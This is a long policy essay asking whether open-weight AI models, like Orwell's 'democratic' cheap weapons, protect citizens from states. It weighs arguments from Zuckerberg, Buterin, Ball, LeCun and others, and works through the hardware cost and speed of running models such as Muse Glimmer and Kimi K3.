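# Open-Weight AI Models and Frontier Compute: Does Freely Available AI Protect Citizens from States?

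## Cheap weapons, costly weapons and AI

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run on their own hardware without the developer's permission. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and people use it through an app or a paid connection. One question in AI policy is whether open-weight models give ordinary people some protection against a powerful state, as George Orwell thought cheap firearms once did. In 1945, Orwell divided weapons into those that favor despots and those that favor the common people. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025), Jay Stanley, a senior policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), applied this division to language models and asked whether they would turn out to be tanks or muskets.

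### Orwell's rule

Orwell published *You and the Atom Bomb* in the socialist weekly *Tribune* on October 19, 1945, about ten weeks after the destruction of Hiroshima. Newspapers had hardly discussed the question he thought most urgent for the public, "How difficult are these things to manufacture?" While the bomb was still a rumor, many people had assumed that almost anybody could build one once physicists split the atom. Orwell thought that if this had been true, small states would have been as powerful as great ones, and the state would have lost much of its power over the individual. But President Truman's remarks suggested that the bomb was enormously expensive and that only three or four countries had the industry to make it.

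Orwell proposed a general rule that an age tends toward despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, but that when the weapon is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance." He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes inherently tyrannical, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic. He acknowledged that people could no doubt find exceptions, and added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it."

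Orwell's main evidence was the gun. The flintlock musket worked fairly well and was so simple that craftsmen almost anywhere could make it, and he credited this combination with the success of the American and French revolutions. The later breech-loading rifle was harder to make, but scores of countries still produced it. It was also cheap, easy to smuggle and sparing of ammunition, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence and sometimes win. In his account, every later advance favored the state over the individual and the industrial country over the poor one. Five states could wage large-scale war in 1939, and by 1945 only three could. He thought the trend could be reversed only by a new weapon, or more broadly a new "method of fighting," that needed no great concentration of industry. The broader phrase matters here because a language model is not a weapon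 in the ordinary sense.

Orwell argued that cheap weapons give the common people a chance, but he did not promise that they bring good government. He wrote that an atomic bomb as easy to make as a bicycle might have ended the centralized police state, but might equally have thrown the world back into barbarism.

Scholars dispute the rule. Broadstreet's *The Perils of Modern Arms* reports evidence that advances in arms technology made popular uprisings less of a threat to autocrats. The historian Priya Satia, in Stanford News' *Great Britain's need for guns, war supplies drove 18th-century industrialism*, denies that ordinary Britons of the musket age had guns at all.

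### Four tests

To apply the rule to anything other than guns, it helps to break it into separate conditions. A weapon favors ordinary people against a state to the extent that:

1. it is cheap to get;
2. an ordinary person can use it without its maker's help;
3. a strong state has no ready answer to it;
4. its force depends on people willing to carry it.

Orwell's wording blurs the difference between weapons that are cheap to get and weapons that are easy to make. Most of the peoples who fought with breech-loading rifles, his own example, could not have built one. They bought or smuggled their rifles, which was possible because there were many producers and no single government could shut off the supply. In the Libertarian Institute's *George Orwell's Case Against the Atomic Bomb* (2025), James Rushmore places AI among the technologies that strengthen the state, partly because individuals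 find a complicated technology hard to reproduce. That reasoning works for the bomb but is weaker for AI, because copying a finished model is far easier than making one.

Besides being able to afford a weapon, the buyer must be able to use it. The historian Carroll Quigley, whom the Independent Institute (1983) quotes, hoped in 1961 for weapons "so cheap to obtain and so easy to use" that guerrillas could make the great arsenals futile and democracy could revive. This second condition requires both ease of use and independence from the manufacturer. A rifle still fires after its manufacturer goes bankrupt or no longer wants the owner as a customer, but only while the cartridges last, which is presumably why Orwell mentioned ammunition.

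Orwell's clause about answers matters because a weapon can remain cheap and widely owned yet protect nobody once states have an answer to it. On his account, the rifle stopped being the dominant weapon because states had tanks and aircraft, not because rifles became expensive. The answer doesn't have to be a better gun. Orwell recalled that people had once expected radio to promote understanding between countries, but it had become a means of insulating one nation from another.

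The fourth condition is implicit in the rifle case, though Orwell did not state it. One rifle adds one person's force, so ten thousand rifles matter only if ten thousand people will take them up, and this holds for the ruler's army as much as for the rebels. Hariri and Wingender, in *A new data set on arms technology adoption, 1816–2023*, credit a version of this idea to the sociologist Stanislav Andreski. Andreski thought that cheap rifles made mass conscription technically possible, and that mass conscription pushed states toward wider political rights. Tanks and aircraft weakened that push by making the mass army obsolete. If Andreski was right, some of the protection people had in the age of the rifle came from rulers needing them as soldiers, whether or not they had a gun at home.

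### Models, weights and compute

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The leading models today are neural networks, which are layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of different strengths. The numbers that set these strengths are the model's weights. The largest models have trillions of parameters, which are the weights and a few related numbers. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, had 117 million, as Stanley notes in *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?* (2025).

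Training software, rather than a programmer, sets a language model's weights. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, roughly the next word, in enormous quantities of text. Stanley's *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "That movie was really." A model might put the chance of "amazing" at 30 percent, of "terrible" at 28 percent and of "disappointing" at 3 percent. When a prediction is poor, the software adjusts the weights slightly. After trillions of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, many facts and skills that nobody programmed into it. A further stage, post-training, turns this raw model into a chatbot, a programming assistant or another useful product. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and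 more specific set of examples.

Language models looked like tanks because they were so expensive to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey by more than 100 experts, says that pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. It estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

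Training a model produces a file of numbers. The file does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable hardware and runs it on an input, which is called inference. Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in chips or arithmetic operations. For about a decade, developers improved their models mainly by using more compute for training. More recently, they have also improved them by using more for inference, because a model can solve harder problems when it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and every step uses compute.

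Stanley compares a model with low inference costs to a railroad, which is expensive to build but comparatively cheap to run. Anyone who obtained a copy of such a model would already have most of its value. The more compute a model needs each time it runs, the more its owner depends on a continuing supply of compute, as a rifle owner depends on cartridges.

### Open weights and open source

Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of how widely developers share their models. It starts with models that only the developer can use. Next come models that people can reach only through the developer's own app, such as the image generator Midjourney, and then models that other companies' software can call over a paid connection, such as Anthropic's Claude. Customers can fine-tune some closed models a little over that connection, but the developer keeps the weights. The important step for Orwell's question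 comes next, when the developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1.

People often call such models open source, usually wrongly. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" for most of them, because the developers leave out the training data and the rest of the training pipeline. Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, produced the framework jointly. Authors of open-source software publish its human-readable code, so others can see how it works and change it. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the best-known definition, asks for four freedoms in AI as well: to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. It holds that weights alone are not enough, because someone with only the weights cannot see how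 the developer arrived at them.

Even supporters of openness disagree about how much a developer has to publish. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) points out that the Initiative's definition requires only "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, not the full data. In *Open vs. Closed* (2025), Stanley suggests a stricter standard for a fully open model, that other researchers could repeat the training and get roughly the same result. DeepSeek would not meet this standard, because it published its weights, a detailed account of its methods and a permissive license, but not its training data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, releases fully open models.

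The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, complains that open-weight models benefit from the reputation of open source but offer few of its advantages, because they are neither transparent nor fully customizable. This is a serious defect for anyone who wants to find out what the maker put into a model or to build the next one. It matters much less to someone who wants a working tool that the maker cannot switch off, just as a rifle's owner does not need the factory's drawings. Publishing the weights is also as permanent as any release can be. Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open-weight one again.

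### Tanks or muskets

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Stanley first thought of a tank, because only a few giant companies had the expertise, data and money to build such a model, and everyone else could use it only on their terms. GPT-4 reportedly cost over $100 million to train in 2023. By August 2025 Stanley was less sure of the comparison. More organizations were building models, their products had become more alike, openly available models could plausibly reach the top tier, and developers had learned to compress models enough to do useful work without a company's servers. Stanley now saw "reasons to hope" that AI would be more like the musket. Some advocates of wide release see even higher stakes, as in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, where the alternatives are "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs."

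Stanley's worry is wider than Orwell's fear of the state. He fears first that one or a few companies will control the models everybody uses. Such companies could slant what people learn, record what they ask and refuse service to those they dislike. He also fears the state, because big companies have historically accommodated authoritarian governments.

Stanley names three developments to watch. One is whether training and running a language model remains "big science," on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a particle collider, or comes within reach of many more groups. The evidence has moved away from AI being a cheap, widely available weapon like the musket. In August 2025 Stanley believed that the returns from larger pre-training runs had fallen sharply, and took this as a sign that the ability to train models was spreading. A year later, money and computing hardware were still becoming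 more concentrated. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) compares present AI systems to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, but notes that computers later shrank, whereas AI systems are growing and moving into larger data centers. Stanley had already noted in 2025 that post-training and inference were absorbing more resources, which favors whoever has the most compute.

People who can run the models they want on their own hardware are out of reach of a company that might censor them or read their queries. Stanley reported that since late 2024 a consumer laptop had been able to run a model as capable as GPT-4. But the best models still ran in data centers, and Stanley also cited Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging service Signal, who said that "people don't want to run their own servers." Although anybody can set up an email server, nearly everybody uses Gmail or one of a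 few other services. Stanley still thought the option was important as an escape valve for the few who use it.

Finally, Stanley expects the health of open models and open research to keep any one company from monopolizing the models people want.

Stanley's list concerns whether people can get a capable model and use it without its maker. It leaves out how a state might respond and whether rulers will keep needing large numbers of willing people. The essay comes closest to discussing a state's response in a remark about photocopiers. Stanley counts the copier as a more democratic technology than the television station, and Soviet dissidents used copiers to spread forbidden texts. Yet some copiers contain fingerprinting technology that can trace a printout to the machine that made it, and even to the person who pressed the button.

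## The case for spreading AI models widely

Stanley hoped that AI would turn out like the musket. Others go further and argue that people need capable models as a defense against whoever holds the strongest ones. They put the argument in different ways, but most versions fit this outline:

1. If only a few companies or governments hold advanced AI, they can dominate everybody else.
2. If nearly everybody has advanced AI, people can use it to resist anyone who tries to dominate them.
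3. A company or government can cut off a model that people reach through somebody else's servers, but nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded.
4. Therefore, open-weight models protect liberty.

The conclusion depends on a further assumption, that the models people can download and afford to run are close enough to the best ones to make a difference. People can keep a weak model they have downloaded, but it doesn't help much against an opponent with a far stronger one. Few advocates state this assumption, and some versions of the argument depend on it much more than others.

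### Different reasons for the same conclusion

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, makes a balance-of-power argument in *The Future is for Everyone*, which he published on August 10, 2026. He thinks no single superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human ability, could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict and the system would have to put some above others. He would rather follow the example of democratic government, in which people and institutions with competing interests check each other. Under his proposal, everyone would have a superintelligent agent, a system that pursues its user's goals and carries out long tasks on their behalf.

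Some gun-rights advocates reach a similar conclusion from the US Constitution. Open Source Defense published *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment* in July 2026, after a 20-day interruption in open access to Anthropic's Fable model. The group says people usually defend technological freedom under the First Amendment, which protects speech, but it thinks the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, suits dangerous technology better. It reads the Second Amendment as resting on the idea that dangerous technology should be decentralized and that the good this does will take care of the harm. This is more a way of thinking about rights than a legal theory, and the group grants that only the First Amendment offers a mainstream legal argument.

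In *The Right to Bear Technology* (2025), Katherine Boyle of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes a looser claim about technology in general and doesn't mention open weights. Boyle calls technology a form of force and credits America's success to a belief that people have a right to use it. But most of the force in Boyle's history is the state's. Silicon Valley's early growth came from radar jammers and missiles, the Defense Department bought 72 percent of all integrated circuits in 1965, and Boyle wants the industry to keep building in the national interest. This history is an odd basis for arguing that technology protects citizens from the state. A right to own a technology also only stops the government from taking it away, and doesn't make it as powerful as what the government has.

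Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and drew the contrast between yeomen and serfs, is mainly concerned with ownership. A company that rents out an AI can set rules for its use, and Alexander thinks users truly own only the models they download. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, similarly warns of a "digital feudalism" in which people cannot inspect, adapt or control the services they use. Alexander is neutral about open weights, however. He doubts that they can last, and thinks there are other ways to avoid serfdom, though fewer and harder ones. He also notes that people with a model's weights can use it but cannot build a better one, as a leading developer can.

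Businesses worry mostly about their suppliers. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24, had 235 company signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep customers from being locked in to one provider, and create competition in chips, cloud services and applications. They concede that one risk is that developers lose control of weights once they release them. They want to protect customers from a handful of AI companies, and don't discuss protecting citizens from a government. They cite the US military's reliance on open-source software as a point in its favor.

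Fight for the Future (2026), a digital-rights group that has long campaigned against Meta's business model, agreed with Zuckerberg about openness on the day his essay appeared. Matt Lane, its senior policy counsel, argued that people need open systems to recognize and counter AI that others use to manipulate, profile or cheat them. He also raised a problem not covered by the three premises: if everyone who uses AI runs a model from Meta, even a fully open-source one, "then we will have lost." Even with their own copies, people would all depend on Meta for the next version.

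Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a related worry about information. In a talk transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he predicted that people will get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and called it dangerous for a handful of companies to own those assistants. CFA Institute (2026) quotes him saying that people will need a wide variety of assistants "for the same reason we need a high diversity of news media." As a remedy, he proposes Project Tapestry, which French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* describes as a plan for many parties to train a shared open model on which others can build their own assistants.

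LeCun's argument doesn't require open models to be as capable as Zuckerberg's does. People who distrust one newspaper can protect themselves by reading another, which needn't be as large or as rich. If the same is true of AI assistants, an open model can protect people even if it is well behind the best closed ones, as long as it is good enough to use and independent of the others. Zuckerberg's argument relies on a balance of power, which requires something closer to equal strength.

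### The superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg uses a thought experiment to argue that wide access protects people. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even with a bad case. If everyone had one, he argues, the courts would deliver justice more fairly and efficiently than they do today, when one side often has more skill and money. He applies the same reasoning to computer security and business competition.

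The example assumes a neutral court. Two brilliant lawyers help produce justice only if a judge independent of both sides hears them and can make the loser obey. If the government is a party to the case and controls the judge, a citizen can lose even when their lawyer has the better argument. Much of what states do to people, such as watching them or refusing them a permit, reaches a judge late or not at all.

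The lawyers also have to be roughly equal. Zuckerberg compares a world in which one person has the lawyer with a world in which everyone does, but a likelier case is that everyone has a lawyer and a few have thousands. Suppose a citizen can afford to run one copy of a model and the government can run ten thousand. At a single hearing the extra copies may add little, because a judge limits how much each side can say and file. They make more difference outside the courtroom, where they can search years of the citizen's records for anything that might support a charge, file motions faster than one copy can answer them, and prepare a new case whenever an old one fails. The citizen's copy may be as capable as each of the government's, but it has far more work to do and may not finish in time.

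A court can correct for some of this by limiting what each side may file, dismissing abusive suits or ordering the government to pay the citizen's costs, but then much of the protection comes from the court's rules. The thought experiment is a good argument for letting everybody have such a lawyer, since a citizen with one copy is still much better off than one with none, but it doesn't show that the citizen and the government would be evenly matched.

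Zuckerberg's own plan would give people unequal access to AI lawyers, because the richest party could hire the most even if each one were cheap. Meta would offer a free version of its agents to billions of people and auction additional compute, which Zuckerberg says would give everyone the lowest possible price. In *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (2026), the media researcher Petter Bae Brandtzaeg replies that auctions distribute things according to purchasing power, not need.

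### More power for individuals, and for the police

Zuckerberg wants a balance of power "that favors individuals," and warns that an imbalance between individuals and government can end in a totalitarian state. Yet he also expects the police and the military to remain more powerful than the public. They already have more weapons and better intelligence, he writes, and they will have more compute, which lets them get more out of the same AI models. In some cases they will also have more advanced models. This advantage is central to his case that society can safely give powerful AI to everyone.

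Zuckerberg proposes that developers give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, along with engineers to help use them. Officials could then repair weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets the finished model. He says this would not cause an imbalance of power. Elsewhere in the essay, though, he says that AI advances so quickly that a lead of even two months is "incredibly valuable" to a company. A similar lead would probably be valuable to a government too.

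The two positions could fit together if the idea is that individuals outweigh the government collectively. Hundreds of millions of personal agents might have more computing power in total than any ministry. But a state prosecutes or searches people one at a time, so the total helps only if people act together. Brandtzaeg complains that Zuckerberg pictures society as billions of individuals pursuing personal goals and largely ignores how they would make decisions together.

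They could also fit together if the law limits the government to using its extra power against criminals. Democracies already arm their police better than their citizens, and many people live freely under that arrangement. This is probably the most sensible reading of the essay, but it changes the argument, because courts, elections and legal rights would then be restraining the state, and they would do so to some extent even if citizens had no AI. Under a tyranny, which is the danger Zuckerberg says he wants to prevent, the government decides who the criminals are, and it has the extra compute and better models.

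Zuckerberg's plan also offers people access to AI more than ownership of it, because Meta would run the personal agents as a service. He promises a fully private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information, much as WhatsApp encrypts messages. That would protect users against surveillance, but Meta, or a government with authority over it, could still change the agent, raise its price or shut it off. Brandtzaeg describes an "illusion of decentralization," in which individuals seem to receive power that stays with the owners of the infrastructure. Zuckerberg defends open models at length and opposes restrictions on foreign ones, but he promises only that Meta will soon resume releasing "some" of its own.

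### Would many AIs stay in balance?

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is as worried about concentrated power as Zuckerberg is, but less confident that distributing AI will prevent it. He argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that even the harshest empires left people some freedom because rulers couldn't pay attention to everything, and that AI could remove that limit. OpenAI was then serving more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin feared that similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country.

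One response is to make sure that many people and companies have powerful AIs, so that none gets far ahead. Buterin calls this an "inherently unstable equilibrium." He bases this partly on Ethereum, whose developers try to keep any one program from running more than half the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70 percent to under 45 percent only because people worked together to reduce it. Buterin adds that many markets become monopolies, and that an AI able to improve itself might quickly surpass the others. One software network is weak evidence about superintelligence, but it does count against Zuckerberg's belief that competing interests balance each other "naturally."

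Buterin's alternative is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include vaccines, encryption and more secure software. He compares their effect to that of mountains, which helped Switzerland and the stateless peoples of upland Southeast Asia stay independent. Buterin judges a technology by whether it helps the defender more than the attacker. A hand grenade does poorly on this test, although it passes Orwell's, which was whether a weapon is cheap and simple.

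Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, warns against promoting decentralized AI without thinking enough about defense. Spreading AI may make it harder for one group to impose a dictatorship. But if attacking remains easier than defending, people live with a constant risk of disaster, and somebody may offer to protect them and then stay in power for good. Buterin is also wary of tight rules on AI, because governments tend to exempt their own militaries from AI safety rules, which could reserve the strongest AI for soldiers.

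*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises the more basic doubt that a large group can build anything a small group can, and more. It adds that many apparently decentralized technologies are produced centrally and only their use is decentralized. Solar panels, for example, can go on anyone's roof, but only a large organization can manufacture them. Open-weight models follow the same pattern, since a few well-funded developers train them and many people run them. Rifle owners could accept a similar dependence on producers because scores of countries made rifles, whereas people who rely on open-weight models need one of a few developers to keep paying to train new ones.

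### Who would pay for the next model?

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that even skeptics rated about as good as the best public models from early in the year. The next day Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, objected on X. cloudmagazin (2026) quotes Ball as calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist." They help people adopt AI faster, but in Ball's view they slow the improvement of the best models by discouraging investment. According to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), Ball thought a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism," with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

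Ball had described part of the mechanism in a June essay that Willison (2026) quotes. A developer spends heavily on training a model and has only a few months after release to earn the money back before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. According to Palladium, research and training can account for more than half of a major developer's compute costs. A company that runs somebody else's open-weight model skips those costs and can charge less. The sooner a good free model appears, the less the original developer earns and the harder it becomes to finance another model, until only governments might have a reason to pay for one.

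Kristian Stout replies that private companies often pay for things that everyone can use for free. The operating system Linux copied many functions of Windows and macOS, yet it became the basis of Android and much of the cloud business because companies made their money on other products that used it. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* makes the same point about the internet, which required enormous investment in cables and data centers. Its basic protocols stayed open, and profits moved to services and applications. Stout also argues, against Ball, that free models are little threat if customers keep paying for the best ones, and that if customers switch, the best models weren't worth the extra price.

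The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a free model may owe some of its quality to an expensive one through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The White House accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Customers who switch to such a model find the copy good enough, but that doesn't mean the original wasn't worth making. As in other free-rider problems, if the original developer then gives up, there is nothing new to copy, and the customers may be worse off too.

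Linux is also a weak precedent because it cost so much less to make than frontier models. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, says in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* that no company has ever given away something that cost a trillion dollars to make in order to sell more of something else. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the researcher Yoav Artzi finds it hard to justify the valuations of the leading AI startups on their apps and hosting alone. Coin Center is right that somebody else might finance new models even if today's developers couldn't, but who that would be matters a great deal to anyone worried about state power.

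Some supporters of openness are happy to involve governments and are less troubled than Ball by public money. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) calls for a research commons, supported by public investment and philanthropy, with enough compute to compete with the leading companies. LeCun, as Ball describes his view, expects a global consortium to build a shared model because AI will be too important for one country to own. Such a consortium would at least be harder for any one government to control.

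Ball discussed LeCun's idea with Lambert in March 2026, before joining OpenAI, and called it a socialist outcome but "not communism." He also described open weights as "the insurance policy" against a government that might want to control the AI its citizens depend on. His main doubt was about who would pay for them, and he suggested sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds. So the July objection is that open weights may destroy the business that produces them, even if they can protect liberty.

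Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, published a more hopeful essay on Windows on Theory the day before Ball's post. Barak accepts that AI systems will keep getting bigger and more expensive, but argues that this doesn't determine who may use them. Barak thinks citizens and legislators can choose to give up some efficiency for individual autonomy, and that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence." The essay answers fatalism more than it answers Ball, because it doesn't explain who would cover the costs.

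Even if Ball is right, people will keep the models they have already downloaded. But those models would become outdated as governments went on paying for better ones. If a government also supplied the public's new models, citizens would depend on it for their defense against it. Competition between governments would help, as it did with rifles, if people could still get models from abroad.

### What the speakers stand to gain

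Many people in this debate have money at stake. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Mike Masnick agrees with Zuckerberg about openness but notes that Zuckerberg became concerned about concentrated power just as Meta was falling behind in AI. Fight for the Future suspects that Meta wants to win the market with free software and then add parts that it controls, as Google did with Android.

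The signatories of the July letter include chipmakers such as NVIDIA and AMD, and companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave that rent out computing power. Free models make their products more valuable because people need hardware to run them. Boyle's employer, Andreessen Horowitz, also signed, and it gains when the companies it backs can build on cheap models. Open Source Defense has an investment arm, and Coin Center campaigns for cryptocurrency, another technology that its users want to keep free of government control.

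On the other side, Ball's employer, OpenAI, sells access to closed models, and free competitors push down its prices. OpenAI still signed the July letter. Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not sign. According to Alexander, it supports open-weight models only if they lack dangerous capabilities.

An argument can be sound even if the person making it profits from it. Commercial motives matter more in judging a company's promise of future releases, because the company can keep its next model closed if releasing it would be unprofitable. Meta, for example, published the weights of Llama 4, but by August 2026 Zuckerberg was promising to "resume" releasing open models.

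## What a downloaded model gives its owner

On August 10, 2026, the day Zuckerberg's essay appeared, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good home computer. Two weeks earlier, Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3, a model nearly a hundred times as large, which it had previously only rented out over the internet. Anyone can download either model for free, but few people could run K3.

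### From download to working model

Both companies published their models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. A release consists mainly of the model's weights. Meta's page for the files, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, offers a 16.8 GB compressed version of the language model. A second file of 1.4 GB lets the model read images, and an optional third makes it faster.

The owner also needs a program to perform the model's calculations. With llama.cpp, a popular free one, one typed command downloads Muse Glimmer and opens a chat page served from the owner's machine. After that the model works offline. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists other programs that supported the model from the first day. Versions of llama.cpp from before the release cannot load the files, so the owner still depends on people who maintain free software, though no longer on Meta's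 servers. This dependence is mild, because a version that works today will keep working.

Kimi K3 is downloaded the same way, but it is much larger. Hyperstack, a company that rents out computing power, counted 96 weight files totaling 1,560.94 GB. The license in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets anyone run, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model. A business that rents out access to models needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million in twelve months, and the largest commercial products must display K3's name. Neither condition applies to people who keep the model and its output to themselves.

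Owners can change how a model behaves by fine-tuning it. Changing every weight takes far more memory than running the model, because standard training software also stores a pending correction for each weight and a record of earlier corrections. The total is roughly 16 bytes per weight, or 480 GB for a model with 30 billion weights. Most hobbyists instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter, that changes the model's output. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, reports that thousands of people made adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion after its release.

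A developer can delete its own page for a model, but by then other people have the files. Three groups that repackage other developers' models accounted for more than 22 percent of the downloads Longpre and colleagues counted in the latest year. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* is one such repackaged copy, and another user's account hosts a copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. A government can outlaw a model, but to get rid of it, it would have to find every private copy. The maker can't repair those copies either. When Meta corrected a mistake in its first Muse Glimmer files, it could only ask people to download them again.

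### Memory, speed and price

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit into the fast memory attached to the chips that process them. The amount is easy to estimate:

memory in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits per parameter, 30 billion parameters need about 15 GB and one trillion need about 500 GB. Developers usually train at 16 bits per parameter, which would make Muse Glimmer about 60 GB. They then shrink the model by rounding each weight to one of a few values, which is called quantization. Across 15 common tests, Meta measured an average loss of 1.0 percent for the 16.8 GB version and 0.2 percent for the 19.7 GB version. The model also needs working memory for the conversation so far. Meta puts the total for the smaller version at 17 to 20 GB, depending on the extras, so it fits on a graphics card with 24 GB.

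The formula gives 1,400 GB for Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters. The actual files are about a tenth larger because the 4-bit format stores an extra scaling number for every 32 weights and Moonshot left some parts of the model uncompressed (listed in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*).

The limit on speed comes from the same memory. For each new token, the chip has to read every weight that takes part in the calculation, so:

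tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

All of Muse Glimmer's weights are active for every token, so generating a token normally requires reading all 16.8 GB from memory. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* describes a top consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory on a 512-bit connection, which can read about 1,790 GB per second. At one token per reading, the ceiling is about 107 tokens per second, and Meta measured 75. Meta reached 233 with the optional third file, a small companion model that guesses a block of tokens for the main model to check all at once. Each reading of the weights can then yield several tokens, so memory speed limits the number of readings per second rather than the number of tokens. On Apple's high-end laptops, Meta measured 24 to 27 tokens per second without the companion, which is still faster than most people read.

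Kimi K3 has a different design, called a mixture of experts. Most of its weights belong to 896 specialized blocks in each layer, and only 16 of them process any one token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's data sheet, puts the active parameters at 104 billion. The owner still has to keep all 2.8 trillion in memory, because the next token may need different blocks, but the chips read only the active ones for each token. The active weights would take up 52 GB if all were stored at 4 bits, but K3's published dimensions imply that a little over half of them are in the uncompressed parts, which raises the figure to roughly 137 GB. A server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips can read 64,000 GB per second, which sets a ceiling of about 470 tokens per second.

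Real speeds are well below that. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running large models, reports 118 tokens per second for one user on sixteen chips of the same generation, and 370 with a companion model. The formula ignores the time chips spend exchanging results when a model is split across many of them.

The gap in price is much wider than the gap in speed. TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026) gives the price at the start of September. Later that autumn, the card was missing from NVIDIA's store and sold for $8,500 on Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*. The Next Web had already found one version at nearly two and a half times NVIDIA's original price, after manufacturers blamed a shortage of memory chips. Windows Central attributes that shortage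 to AI companies. People who want to run a model at home are therefore competing for memory with the companies whose services they want to avoid.

Kimi K3 barely fits on one server with eight B300 chips. The American dealer Exxact priced such a server at $413,237 before shipping and tax, and Scan's *PNY NVIDIA DGX 8x B300 2,100GB AI Server System* lists one in Britain for £539,999.99. DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* offers one for rent from $40,228 a month. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older H100 chips for $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month. Mid-sized models need much less hardware. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion parameters, so a 4-bit version would take up about 188 GB and fit on a single B300.

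A private copy of K3 is also poor value for one person. Running nonstop at 118 tokens per second, it would produce about 306 million tokens in a month. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists a price of $15 per million output tokens, so the same text would cost about $4,600 from Moonshot, plus a charge for input. Renting the eight-chip server costs nearly nine times as much, and vLLM needed sixteen chips to reach that speed. A host can charge so little because each reading of the weights serves many customers at once. Someone who runs a large model alone pays for capacity that sits mostly unused, so even people who care about independence have a strong reason to share a server or buy from a host.

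Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) estimates how much capability people give up on smaller hardware, using an index of AI ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best model that runs on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla presumably counts K3 among the models that need more than one server. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more chips, which suits a business with many customers.

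### What the maker keeps

Owning the weights of K3 does not give someone the means to make K4. The most obvious thing missing is the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of the data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Meta describes Muse Glimmer's data in one sentence, which mentions public sources, third parties and information from Meta's own products and services. Among the downloads that Longpre and colleagues studied, the share that were of models whose training data was available to others fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. Fully open models still exist, and Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its data and training code along with the weights.

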